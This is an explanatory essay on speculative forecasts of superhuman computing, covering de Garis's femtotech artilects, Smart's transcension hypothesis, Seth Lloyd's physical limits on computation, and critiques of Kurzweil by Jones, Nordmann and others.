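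A nanotechnological computer would have to fill a cube 1,000 kilometres on each side to match one cubic centimetre of a femtotechnological computer. It would still think more slowly, because a signal would take more than three thousandths of a second to cross it. De Garis told Nason (2007), in *Hugo de Garis*, that artilects could not overcome this by growing, since a large enough one would collapse into a black hole. Daily Grail's *Are Super-Intelligent Aliens Hiding Within Our Atoms?* quotes his conclusion that an artilect made with nanotechnology "will not be able to compete with his femto-based cousins" and will probably rebuild itself at their scale. The same reasoning then applies to any smaller scale that exists.

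The physicist Frank Wilczek independently reached part of this conclusion. As Centauri Dreams reports in *Computation Between the Stars* (2018), he argued that thinkers who need up-to-date information from one another have to stay close together, because no message travels faster than light. A civilisation that wanted to be both quick and coherent would therefore keep its technology small. This is a reason to keep a mind compact, but it doesn't show that anything smaller than an atom can compute, which de Garis's conclusion also requires. Drexler, who also gave Kurzweil a pessimistic answer, dismissed the idea when de Garis raised it at a meeting in the early 1990s.

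De Garis reasons that if older civilisations elsewhere have followed this path, whole societies may be living inside particles. Centauri Dreams' *SETI at the Particle Level* (2014) quotes his proposal to search for them and his question about why particles of one type are such "carbon copies" of each other. Electrons are identical because they are all disturbances of a single field. Their sameness is also evidence against his idea, because particles would have to be in different internal states to store information. If electrons came in many internal versions, more than two could share an orbital in an atom, and the periodic table would look quite different. Protons and neutrons obey the same exclusion rule inside the nucleus.

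### Smart's transcension hypothesis

The American futurist John Smart extends the idea of inward growth to its physical limit in his transcension hypothesis, which he presented at a Royal Society conference in 2010 and published in full in 2012. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) restates it as the claim that intelligent life, wherever it arises, may be "developmentally-fated" to move into ever smaller and denser places.

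The word "developmentally" comes from biology. Identical twins differ in many small, unpredictable ways, but both pass through the same stages from embryo to adult. Smart thinks the history of the universe is also mostly unpredictable, but that a few processes lead to the same result wherever they occur, as when two similar stars age in the same way.

He then looks for such a process in the history of complexity, and finds that the most complex systems have occupied smaller and smaller places, from galaxies to the surfaces of planets, then living cells, brains and computer chips. Each new kind of system did more with a given amount of space, time, energy and matter. If that is a developmental trend, civilisations will keep gaining more by making their computers denser than by spreading out. Black holes are the densest objects physics allows, so the trend would end in something close to a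 black hole.

Smart believes a civilisation would have reasons to want this. Clocks run slowly in strong gravity, so minds near a black hole would see events in the outside universe speed up. Black holes can also merge, which might bring together civilisations that had been too far apart to talk. In the meantime they would avoid sending messages, because advice from an advanced civilisation would make younger ones more alike and leave each with less to contribute. He offers this as one explanation for why we haven't detected other civilisations. He also predicts that every civilisation's radio leakage should stop as it turns inward.

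The biological comparison is the weakest step. Embryos develop reliably because they inherit genes that natural selection has tested in many earlier embryos. Nobody has observed an earlier universe from which ours could have inherited anything. Smart suggests that black holes may produce new universes, which would allow ours to have inherited traits from a parent universe, but this idea is speculative too.

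A mind deep in a black hole's gravity would also lose Moravec's contest, because its neighbours would see it think more slowly than the same machine farther out. Smart's forecast therefore requires civilisations to go inward without fearing those that stay outside. It also requires nearly all of them to do so, since a single one that kept expanding could fill a galaxy. He expects exceptions to be very rare, as developmental failures are in living things.

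### Why a much larger machine part would keep the human part

Kurzweil and de Garis make similar estimates of how far the machine part of a merged mind will surpass the biological part, but they disagree about whether the result is still human. Kurzweil expects the machine part to be billions of times more capable by the 2040s, and he considers the result an expanded human. De Garis puts the biological part at a trillionth of the whole, which is only about ten doublings beyond Kurzweil's figure, and he considers the result an artilect (artificial intellect) in disguise.

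The difference in speed shows the problem more clearly than the difference in size. Moravec writes that a mind in fast hardware might have a year of thoughts in one second. If such a mind asked its biological part a question and the answer took half a second, the wait would feel like six months, so the mind would soon stop asking. Smart's hypothesis leaves open what happens to the biological part, because it requires only that each civilisation's leading minds stop being biological.

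Defenders of merger can reply that staying the same person doesn't depend on keeping the same neurons. A woman of sixty has little in common with the girl she was at six, but she counts as the same person because at each stage of her life she remembered the one before and kept most of what she had cared about. On this view, a merged mind that keeps its memories and values through every upgrade can lose its neurons and still be the same person. Moravec says something similar about the species when he tells Platt that robots will be "a continuation of us", and that their arrival is no more an extinction than the arrival of a new generation of children.

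This is a good answer to de Garis's argument about the trillionth. Memories would take up 10^15 bits, a negligible amount for a mind of that size. Values don't need a large share of the capacity either. A very small part of a mind could hold the aims that the rest of it serves, just as a thermostat is a small part of a heating system but sets the temperature.

This reply is less successful against Moravec. The people in his scenario also remember every earlier stage and choose each purchase themselves. They still end up as AIs, because with each purchase they give up a little of what made them slow. Remembering the earlier stages does not prevent that, so the reply depends on people keeping the same values through a long series of upgrades while competitors gain by dropping theirs. Merged minds might keep their values if they were strong enough early on to set the rules of the competition.

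De Garis's newborn is an even harder case, because if the machine part is there from the start, the baby has almost no memories or settled values for it to carry forward.

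## The upper limits that known physics sets

Kurzweil, Moravec and de Garis all assume that matter can do far more computing than anyone gets out of it today. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, calculated how fast a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could run, and how much it could store, if only the laws of physics limited it. He called this computer the "ultimate laptop" and did not predict who would build one or when. Kurzweil's figure of 5 × 10^50 calculations per second for a kilogram of matter comes from Lloyd's paper.

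Lloyd's limits depend only on constants of nature: the speed of light c, the gravitational constant G, Boltzmann's constant k, and the reduced Planck constant ħ (about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds), which sets the scale of quantum effects. He could therefore calculate the limits without knowing what technology computers will use in a hundred years.

### Energy limits speed

A quantum system with one exact energy never measurably changes. To change, it has to be in a superposition, a combination of states with different energies. Each of these states has a phase, which turns like a clock hand at a rate proportional to the state's energy. The system changes as the angles between the hands change.

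The simplest case is an equal combination of a state with zero energy and a state with energy E₁. At first both hands point the same way, and the system represents 0. When the second hand has made half a turn, the system has reached a new state that a measurement can always tell from the old one, and this state represents 1. (Physicists call two such states orthogonal.) Half a turn is π radians and the hand turns at E₁/ħ radians per second, so flipping the bit takes πħ/E₁ seconds. The average energy E of the combination is half of E₁, which gives

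t = πħ / 2E

A more elaborate combination of energies might seem able to do better. Margolus and his colleague Lev Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998) that none can, and this is the Margolus-Levitin bound. Deffner and Campbell (2017), in *Quantum speed limits*, give the proof in a few lines. Suppose a share pₙ of the combination has energy Eₙ. When the system reaches a state orthogonal to its first one, two sums over all the energies must both be zero: the sum of pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ) and the sum of pₙ sin(Eₙt/ħ). For any x of zero or more,

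cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Substituting Eₙt/ħ for x, multiplying by pₙ and summing over all the energies gives 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, because the cosine and sine terms sum to zero. So t must be at least πħ/2E, where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy.

Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm had found a bound of the same form in 1945, using the spread of the energies instead of their average. That bound can be useless on its own, because the spread may be infinite even when the average is finite. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, proved that only an equal combination of two energy states reaches both bounds. Lloyd notes that small quantum computers already flip their bits as fast as the tiny energy involved in each flip allows.

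This energy has to be present during the operation, but a reversible computer can in principle recover it afterwards and reuse it, unlike the heat in the Landauer limit, which is lost.

A kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or 9.0 × 10^16 joules, about as much as 21 million tonnes of TNT release. If all of this energy went into flipping bits, a one-kilogram computer could perform 2E/πħ = 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. This is Lloyd's figure, which counts flips back and forth between two states. Margolus and Levitin's figure of about 3 × 10^33 operations per second per joule gives half as many, because it applies to a computer that passes through a long series of different states.

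Dividing a fixed amount of energy among more logic gates does not raise the total number of operations per second. If N gates share energy E equally, each has E/N and runs N times more slowly than a single gate with all of it. Together they perform N × 2(E/N)/πħ = 2E/πħ operations per second, the same as the single gate. Whether a few fast gates or many slow ones are better depends on whether the problem splits into parts that can be computed in parallel.

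### Entropy limits memory

A system with W distinguishable states can store log₂ W bits. Its entropy is S = k ln W, so the number of bits is S/(k ln 2). A kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre can therefore store at most S_max/(k ln 2) bits, where S_max is its greatest possible entropy.

Entropy is greatest when the energy is free to take any form, which means that the kilogram no longer consists of atoms. Lloyd borrowed a method that cosmologists use for the early universe and treated the litre as a box of extremely hot light. The energy of light in a volume V at temperature T is

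E = π²V(kT)⁴ / 15(ħc)³

With 9.0 × 10^16 joules in one litre, the temperature is 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin, which Lloyd rounds to a billion. The entropy of the light is 4E/(3T), or 2.0 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, which corresponds to 2.1 × 10^31 bits, compared with about 10^10 bits stored by laptops in 2000.

This is an estimate, because an exact answer would require a complete theory of particles and gravity. But the entropy grows only with the fourth root of the number of kinds of particle in the box, so if Lloyd were wrong about that number by a factor of 10,000, the memory would change by only a factor of ten. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a much looser bound that applies to any form of matter or energy of a given size. It would allow about 10^42 bits in this case, but as far as anyone knows, only black holes reach it.

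### Compressing the laptop into a black hole

If the ultimate laptop uses all its memory, each bit can flip about 2.5 × 10^19 times per second. Light takes a third of a billionth of a second to cross the computer's one-litre volume, so a bit on one side flips nearly ten billion times before a signal from the other side arrives. Such a computer suits problems that split into many independent parts, but would waste most of its speed on a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the last.

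Making the computer smaller shortens the delay. Its energy stays the same, so it performs the same total number of operations per second, but its memory shrinks and each bit flips faster. A kilogram can be compressed only until its radius reaches 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, more than 500 billion times smaller than a proton's, because it then becomes a black hole.

| One kilogram as | Operations per second | Bits stored | Flips per bit per second |
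|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per atomic nucleus | 10^40 | 10^25 | 10^15 |
| Hot light in one litre | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2.1 × 10^31 | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| A black hole | 5.4 × 10^50 | 3.8 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^34 |

In the black hole, a signal can travel round to the far side in about the time it takes to flip a bit, so communication between the parts no longer delays the computation. But the hole stores only about 4,800 terabytes, which would fit on a few hundred large hard drives. A black hole stores the most information of any object of its size, but Lloyd's litre of light stores over 500 trillion times as much for the same mass. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, incorrectly describes a black hole as the most that any material of the same mass can store.

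Getting an answer out of a black hole would be harder still. Black holes lose energy as radiation, and small ones lose it fastest. A one-kilogram hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after at most about 10^32 operations. Its user would have to encode the problem in the matter that formed the hole and then read the answer from the radiation released as it exploded. This could work only if the radiation carries information about what went in. Stephen Hawking bet the physicist John Preskill that it doesn't, and conceded in 2004, but physicists still disagree about how the information gets out. Lloyd wrote that until there was a theory of quantum gravity, no one would know whether the black-hole limits could be reached even in principle, and that no known technology could compress matter into a black hole.

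Gravity sets two further limits. The greatest mass that a sphere can hold without collapsing into a black hole is proportional to the sphere's width. Stephen Hsu concluded in *Physical limits on information processing* (2006) that gravity therefore caps the rate of operations in a given space. Doubling a computer's width multiplies its volume by eight but at most doubles its maximum rate. This cap doesn't constrain the ultimate laptop, because a litre could hold about seven times the mass of the Earth before it collapsed.

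The other limit applies to a processor that does one step at a time. A signal has to cross it at every step, so a faster processor must be smaller, and gravity limits how small it can be. *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (2009) puts the maximum at about 10^43 steps per second, whatever the processor's mass. The ultimate laptop could reach its full speed only with tens of millions of such processors running at once.

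### Lloyd's own warnings

Lloyd wrote that there is "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained", however clever designers become. In a talk on the website Edge, *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?* (2001), he joked that a computer at these limits had severe packaging problems, since switching it on might destroy Boston. Science News' *Going to digital extremes* said the fastest version would turn all its mass into energy on its first and only run.

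The calculation also assumes complete control of what is inside the box, so a stronger box would not be enough. Lloyd used the entropy of hot light only to count the available states. While it computes, the laptop has to be in exactly one of those states at each moment, and its operator has to steer it to the right next one and keep out every disturbance. Lloyd said such control would be difficult to attain and is impossible in current practice. Engineers run quantum computers at low energies and temperatures so that they can control the parts precisely. Correcting errors at full speed would also produce an enormous amount of heat.

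He was more hopeful that such exotic matter could run a program. Almost any quantum system whose parts interact in a controllable way can in principle carry out any computation, and even the electric force between two charged particles is enough. His most extreme real example is a collision between heavy atomic nuclei in the accelerator at Brookhaven, New York, which by his estimate performs about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits in 10^-25 seconds. Physicists can choose how the nuclei collide, but nobody has a way to make the collision compute something useful.

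Lloyd thought people might get much closer to the limit on memory than to the limit on speed, because storing one bit per atom breaks no physical law and doesn't require an explosion. A kilogram of ordinary matter has about 10^25 nuclei. If each nucleus stored a bit, and electrical forces between nuclei and electrons switched the bits, each bit could flip about 10^15 times per second. That gives the 10^40 operations per second in the table, a hundredth of the figure Kurzweil uses for a kilogram of matter that stays cool. Still, reading out just 1% of the machine's memory, or 10^23 bits, one after another at 10^12 bits per second would take thousands of years.

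Lloyd came closest to giving a date when he estimated that computers would match the ultimate laptop in about 250 years if computing power kept growing at its historical pace. He called it highly unlikely that this growth would continue, because the trend "is a law of human ingenuity, not of nature".

### Whether energy alone limits computing

In 1962, before Lloyd calculated his limit, the mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed that a system of mass M could process at most Mc²/h bits per second, where h is 2πħ. For a kilogram that is 1.4 × 10^50, a quarter of Lloyd's figure. But Bremermann's derivation was faulty. He started from communication theory, in which the energy of random noise limits how much information a channel can carry, and treated that noise energy as the energy uncertainty in Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. *Quantum speed limits and the maximal rate of information production*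 (2019) calls this step unsound because the two quantities are generally unrelated. Bekenstein had earlier criticised the argument and offered a different derivation. Margolus and Levitin avoided the problem by asking how fast a system can change state, rather than how fast it can send bits.

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how often a system can move from one distinguishable state to another. Lloyd assumed that every logical operation requires such a move, but Jordan (2017) showed in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that this assumption can fail.

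Jordan's design is a quantum computer with a built-in clock, a row of quantum bits along which a single 1 travels. The position of the 1 records how many steps are complete. If the 1 were always in one place, a program of a million steps would take the computer through a million distinguishable states. Jordan instead spreads the 1 out, as quantum mechanics allows, into a wave as long as the whole program. He also adds idle steps before and after the program, so that the wave starts entirely before the program and ends entirely after it. As the wave moves along the row, the computer passes through only about three distinguishable states, whether the program has a thousand steps or a trillion. The exact time of any one step is uncertain, but the steps still happen in the right order because their timings are linked.

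The whole program then takes about as long as the Margolus-Levitin bound requires for flipping a single bit a few times. The bound still holds, but it no longer limits the number of operations. In the mathematical model, a given amount of energy sets no upper limit on computing speed.

Jordan doubts that the real universe allows unlimited speed. In his design, a longer program runs faster on a fixed amount of energy only if the forces between the quantum bits grow stronger. If the forces stay the same, lengthening the program reduces the energy it needs but doesn't make it run faster. He also leaves open whether such a delicate wave could survive noise and imperfect parts.

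Jordan argues that a limit returns if bits have a maximum density and signals have a maximum speed. If each atom in a kilogram stores one bit, a signal at the speed of light takes about 10^-18 seconds to reach the next atom. With 10^25 atoms, that allows roughly 10^43 operations per second between neighbours. Even without the energy argument, a computer made of ordinary atoms would fall far short of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. For matter much denser than atoms, the limit would depend on how many bits fit into a region of space, and Jordan warns that the ordinary idea of one bit being next to another may then fail because of gravity.

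The physicist Lee Smolin replied to Lloyd in the Reality Club, Edge's discussion forum. In a separate Edge talk, *Information and Computation*, he discussed Bekenstein's bound, which he called a conjecture. He was wary of how he and his colleagues use the word "information", sometimes "even when we don't really know what we're talking about". His caution applies most to the black-hole computer, which depends on that kind of reasoning. It applies less to the one-litre laptop, whose memory follows from the ordinary physics of hot light.

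### What so many operations could achieve

A cipher key is a string of bits that unlocks an encrypted message, and the crudest way to find one is to try every possibility. The ultimate laptop, running at the limit, would perform 1.7 × 10^58 operations in a year, or about 2^193. If testing a key took only one operation, it could try every 193-bit key in that year, but not every 194-bit key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys. Many everyday ciphers use 256-bit keys. The laptop would need about 7 × 10^18 years to try all of those, some 500 million times the age of the universe.

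Adding more matter raises the limit surprisingly little. Turning the entire Earth into ultimate laptops would raise it from 193 bits to 275. Turning the whole universe into a computer, which Kurzweil estimates could perform 10^90 calculations per second, would raise it to 323. The billionfold increase on which he based his date for the Singularity is thirty doublings, so it would add thirty bits to the limit for this problem.

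Extra speed helps more with other problems. Doubling the detail of a weather simulation in every direction takes about sixteen times as much computing, because it requires eight times as many cells and twice as many time steps. A billion times the computing power would therefore make the simulation nearly 180 times finer. No one knows how much a mind would gain from the same increase, and we can't work it out by counting operations.

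A better search method can help more than adding matter to the computer. In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover published a method for a quantum computer to search a list in about the square root of the usual number of steps. With 2^193 steps, a quantum computer using this method could search keys almost twice as long. But the steps have to run one after another, so a machine like the ultimate laptop, which gets its speed from many parts working in parallel, could not take full advantage of the method.

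Until October 2026, many computer scientists believed that no method could avoid this kind of exponential growth for some problems. Their standard example was 3-SAT, which asks whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the number of steps needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some constant c > 0. If so, each doubling of computing power could increase the number of variables a computer can handle by only a fixed amount. Trying every combination gains one variable per doubling. The best guaranteed methods before 2026 took about 1.31^n steps and gained between two and three variables per doubling, so 2^193 operations would have been enough for about 500 variables.

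OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in work released on 26 October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, says that the computer program Lean checked the proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation that month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. One of its internal Claude models had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. The exponent now grows more slowly than n, so each doubling of computing power adds more variables as the problems get larger. A hypothetical method that took 2^√n steps, for example, could handle about 37,000 variables with the same 2^193 operations. The gain required no change in hardware, and no calculation of physical limits could have predicted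 it.

The result doesn't make it practical to break ordinary ciphers. The search for a 256-bit key has many thousands of variables when written as a 3-SAT problem, and a method that is faster for sufficiently large problems may still take more than 2^256 steps on this one. No one knows whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. This question is called P versus NP. If the answer is yes, a modest computer with the right program could solve problems that an ultimate laptop couldn't solve by trying every possibility.

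## The case that these forecasts go beyond known physics and engineering

Lloyd calculated how much computing the laws of physics permit, and warned that no one may ever build a machine that reaches those limits. Kurzweil, Moravec and de Garis expect future engineers, human or not, to come close. Critics usually object that they treat the fact that physics allows such machines as if it showed how to build them. They seldom accuse them of breaking a law of nature.

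### What physics allows and what people can build

The British physicist Richard Jones collected his essays on the subject in a free book, *Against Transhumanism* (2016). Transhumanism is the movement that wants to use technology to remove the limits of the human body and mind. Jones calls the movement "technically wrong, ideologically suspect, and damaging to the way we talk about technology" on *Transhumanism*, the web page where he released the book.

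Jones's technical argument starts from the living cell. Cells are full of machines made of single molecules, so such machines are possible. But they work in warm water, where other molecules constantly collide with them, and they make use of the collisions. Their existence therefore doesn't prove that a tiny factory with stiff rods and gears would work. In a blog post, *The slow road to digital matter*, Jones points to two methods that have produced atomically precise structures in the laboratory. One led to the molecular motors for which Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the other, founded by Ned Seeman, builds with DNA. Both borrow from biology, and neither looks much like the miniature machinery that Drexler proposed.

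The human brain proves that a kilogram or so of matter can think, but it isn't evidence that a kilogram of anything could do 10^26 times as much.

The German philosopher Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, separates physical possibility, which covers everything that doesn't contradict the laws of nature, from technical possibility, which covers what humans can build. To build something that is physically possible, engineers need materials, a way to make the parts, control over errors, and funding that lasts until the thing works. The United States spent about fifteen years and a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered bomber. Such a plane wouldn't have contradicted the laws of nature, and in the 1950s a working reactor flew aboard a converted bomber, though it never powered the engines. But shielding the crew took too much weight, missiles could do the same job, and President Kennedy cancelled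 the programme in 1961.

The best reply comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can achieve anything the laws of nature don't forbid, given the right knowledge. If no amount of knowledge could bring about some change to matter, that would be a regularity in nature. Regularities in nature have explanations in natural law, so the change would be forbidden. If Deutsch is right, a sceptic who calls something allowed by physics but permanently unbuildable is only describing what engineers know today.

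Deutsch's argument is strong, but it doesn't establish when, or whether, anyone will acquire the knowledge and use it. Jones can still dispute the likelihood and timing of the forecasts, and he may be content with that. Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist who reviewed the book, commented on Jones's page that Jones seemed open to even the most visionary hopes eventually coming true, and that he himself did not think the technologies were imminent. After reading Kurzweil's 2005 book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, that people might have nanobots and uploaded minds in a century, but that this was less likely than his fellow technology enthusiasts commonly supposed. Like Jones and Prisco, he could accept Deutsch's argument and still reject the predicted date of 2045.

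### How "if" turns into "will"

Nordmann mainly criticizes arguments that begin with something that might be possible, drop the "if", and end with a consequence that needs attention now. One of his examples is ageing. If people could conquer it, they could reasonably ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Without the "if", anyone who doubts the research today is already complicit in murder, however remote its success. According to Jones's post *Against nanoethics*, Nordmann complained that it is too much to ask citizens to believe in, and even prepare for, a near future in which people can build whatever physics doesn't plainly rule out.

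Dropping the "if" matters most in an argument with many steps. Kurzweil's merger requires cheap computing, a detailed understanding of the brain, nanobots that work in capillaries, a body that tolerates billions of them, and a link that makes the machine part of the person's own thinking. If each has an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it have come true, the chance of all five is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. A reader who meets them one chapter at a time and finds each fairly likely can easily end up believing the whole forecast.

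In the ninth chapter of his book, Kurzweil openly jumps from a claim about what physics permits to a prediction about what companies will manage to make and sell. He says that the least matter and energy needed to handle a bit is "vanishingly small", and concludes that "we can confidently predict" the growth of information technology through the coming century.

Nordmann also describes the draft minutes of a workshop on connecting brains to computers. Paralysed patients had learned to spell out words by concentrating, at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute about four years later. The minutes suggested that a similar rate of progress might bring the speed of natural speech by 2020. Ordinary speech runs at roughly 150 words a minute, or about 6,000 bits in the same code. Two measurements are not enough to show how the speed would grow. Patients would reach ordinary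 speech around 2013 if their speed kept multiplying by twenty every four years, but not until after 2600 if it kept rising by the same amount each year.

In 2023 two American teams decoded attempted speech from the brains of paralysed patients at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The forecast was some years too early, but it wasn't foolish. Nordmann's second objection has held up better. He argued that a thought has meaning and may not be something anyone can locate in one brain, so faster spelling is not a step towards transmitting thoughts. The 2023 systems read the brain's commands to the mouth and throat, which is different from reading what a person is thinking.

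Nordmann's criticism was weaker on artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption, and that people should consider the alternative. Nordmann thought this reversed the burden of proof, and compared it to creationists demanding that biologists prove evolution absolutely. AI has advanced so far since then that Bostrom's advice now looks much better than Nordmann's objection.

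That failure points to the best defence of speculation, which is that a severe enough outcome can be worth preparing for even when it's unlikely, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Nordmann answers that ethical concern is scarce, and that worrying about remote futures takes attention away from present technologies that need it. He prefers how people approached global warming, satisfying themselves that the trend was real before looking for remedies. But someone has to think about a danger before anyone can establish that it's real. Nordmann is right that a possibility is not a forecast, but his rule for deciding which possibilities to ignore is much less reliable.

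Forecasters can also make the future seem present by describing it as more of the same. Kurzweil, for example, points out that people already have artificial parts and asks where anyone would draw the line. Nordmann draws it between technologies like glasses and railways, which let a limited body do more in the world, and the proposed ones, which would remove the limits themselves. The line isn't sharp, since Nordmann has to class vaccines with glasses even though a vaccine changes the immune system for years. Still, a long series of devices that work around human limits is poor evidence that anyone is about to remove those limits.

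### The claim that a later intelligence will find the way

Kurzweil argues that each level of intelligence will work out how to reach the next. He can therefore answer the objection that nobody knows a method by saying that a far greater intelligence will find one, and the objection that physics rules it out by saying that our physics may be incomplete. It is hard to think of a laboratory result this year that would count against his prediction, and critics conclude from this that the prediction has no support either.

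The rule for updating odds makes the objection more exact. For any observation,

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the observation if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

Nobody today knows how to compute with the insides of atoms. We should expect this ignorance equally whether such computing is impossible or is possible but centuries away, so it leaves the odds about the same. Kurzweil is therefore right that present ignorance doesn't show that nobody will ever succeed, but the appeal to a greater intelligence gives no reason to think that somebody will.

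Parts of Kurzweil's forecast can be checked, such as whether a machine passes the Turing test by 2029 and how much computing $1,000 buys in 2045. His prediction that nanobots would be scanning brains from the inside during the 2020s already looks very unlikely to come true. The Singularity itself is harder to check, and The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* calls it "somewhat hard to pin down by design". Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, sees a deeper problem. In an interview reported in Gilman (2026), *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, he says every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment just before lift-off. If something doubles every year, the latest year's growth always roughly equals everything that came before, so people can say at any date that the great change is about to happen.

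Kurzweil replies to critics in his ninth chapter. The chemist Richard Smalley had called medical nanobots "silly". Kurzweil answers that scientists are rightly cautious about their current work, but that this habit makes them bad judges of what several generations of later work could do. His more interesting reply compares information technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but physicists can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the behaviour of the gas as a whole. Similarly, he says, nobody can predict which company or design will win, but the overall power of information technology follows a smooth curve.

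Kurzweil's comparison of technological progress to a gas supports his forecasts about the price of computing but weakens his forecast that humans will merge with machines. A gas contains trillions of trillions of molecules, and physicists know why their differences average out. By Kurzweil's own count, computing has changed its basic technology only four times in a century, which leaves far fewer events to average. His merger forecast also includes nanobots in the capillaries, a particular design for a particular job, which by his own account is the kind of thing people can't reliably predict.

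Other critics doubt that a lack of intelligence is what holds engineers back. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), says that a chip takes three months to make, with little human involvement. Parts arrive late or fail after twenty minutes, and thinking harder doesn't speed up shipping from China. Hotz still thinks machines or some hybrid will probably succeed humanity in the long run. Kurzweil could reply that a greater intelligence would design a factory that didn't need three months. It might, but it would still have to build the factory and wait for the results of its experiments. Hotz's argument is therefore a good reason to expect delay, but only a weak reason to expect failure.

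### What the jet engine shows

Kurzweil cites the jet aircraft as an example of a supposed limit that turned out not to be real. He writes that early in the history of aviation, a consensus analysis apparently showed that jets were infeasible. His source is a 1924 report by Edgar Buckingham for the American government's aviation committee.

Buckingham concluded only that jets could not compete at the speeds then in prospect. He calculated that at 250 miles an hour a simple jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller for the same useful power, and would need heavier and more complicated machinery. He also found that the disadvantage shrank as the aircraft flew faster. A German jet flew in 1939, and jets later outperformed propellers at speeds well beyond the ones he had considered.

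This gives Jones's readers good reason to doubt confident pessimism about engineering, but it is not evidence that engineers can get around a law of physics. Jet builders did not break any physical limit Buckingham had found. They flew faster and made better engines, and his own calculation showed why speed would help. The example also suffers from selection bias, because people remember successes like the jet more than failures like the nuclear-powered bomber.

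### A test case: has the speed of light changed?

Kurzweil's hope of getting round the speed of light gives a rare chance to see what happens when this kind of optimism meets a measurement. It rested partly on the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists write it as

α = e² / (4πε₀ħc)

where e is the charge of the electron, ε₀ is the electric constant, and ħ and c are the reduced Planck constant and the speed of light. If α fell while the other quantities stayed fixed, c must have risen.

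The evidence came from Oklo in Gabon, where about two billion years ago groundwater and rich uranium ore sustained a natural nuclear reaction for several hundred thousand years. One form of samarium absorbs slow neutrons strongly because their energy matches an excited state of the nucleus. A slight change in α would spoil the match, so the amount of that samarium left in the ore can be used to calculate α at the time. The calculation also requires the speeds of the neutrons, which depended on how hot and wet the reactor was. In 2004 Steve Lamoreaux and Justin Torgerson at Los Alamos National Laboratory used a new estimate of those speeds and found that α had fallen by 4.5 parts in 10^8. Kurzweil wrote that this, if confirmed, opened the door "just enough" for a future intelligence to swing it wide.

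It wasn't confirmed. In 2006 Lamoreaux himself, with Christopher Gould and Eduard Sharapov, published a new analysis based on more realistic models of two of the Oklo reactors. They traced the conflict between earlier results to differences in the models researchers had used. They put the change between −1.1 and +2.4 parts in 10^8, a range that includes zero and excludes the figure of 4.5.

Atomic clocks offer a separate check, because two clocks based on different atomic transitions respond differently to α. If α drifts, one clock gains on the other. The 2004 Oklo result, spread evenly over two billion years, would mean a drift of about 2.3 parts in 10^17 per year. A comparison by American physicists in 2008 had a margin of error about that large, so it couldn't confirm or rule out such a drift. In 2021 physicists at Germany's national metrology institute measured a drift of 1.0 ± 1.1 parts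 in 10^18 per year. A steady drift at the Oklo rate would have been about twenty times their margin of error. The clocks can't exclude a change that happened long ago and then stopped, but the 2006 analysis covers the whole period.

Kurzweil also cited a 2001 report by the astronomer John Webb that α was different in the distant past, based on light from quasars, the very bright centres of young galaxies. Kurzweil took this as a second hint of the same kind, but Webb's result implied that α had increased rather than decreased, and the change was more than a hundred times larger than in the first case.

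Even if confirmed, a rise of 4.5 parts in 10^8 in the speed of light would have added only about 13 metres per second. To cross the observable universe in two centuries, a signal would have to travel more than two hundred million times faster than light does now.

Kurzweil based none of his dates on this idea, so the case doesn't affect his forecast for 2045. It does give the critics' charge limited support. The measurement could be proven wrong, and it didn't hold up, but the expectation that a greater intelligence will get past the speed of light never depended on it. Kurzweil also had wormholes as an alternative.

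### Motives, faith and who would benefit

Many critics ask why people want to believe these forecasts. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* repeats a New York Times report that Kurzweil intends to live for hundreds of years and to bring back the dead, including his father. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, argues that Silicon Valley has an ideology of technological salvation. He says it treats every problem as technical, suits businesses that need endless growth, and promises escape from all limits, including death.

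Gilman compares the whole discussion to religion. He draws on the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who thought communism and fascism had tried to achieve through politics the end of history that religion had placed in heaven. Gilman sees the same pattern in people who expect AI to soon bring either paradise or extinction. Kelly accepts the old joke about a "rapture of the nerds", and finds it silly that people seem to consider no outcome in between.

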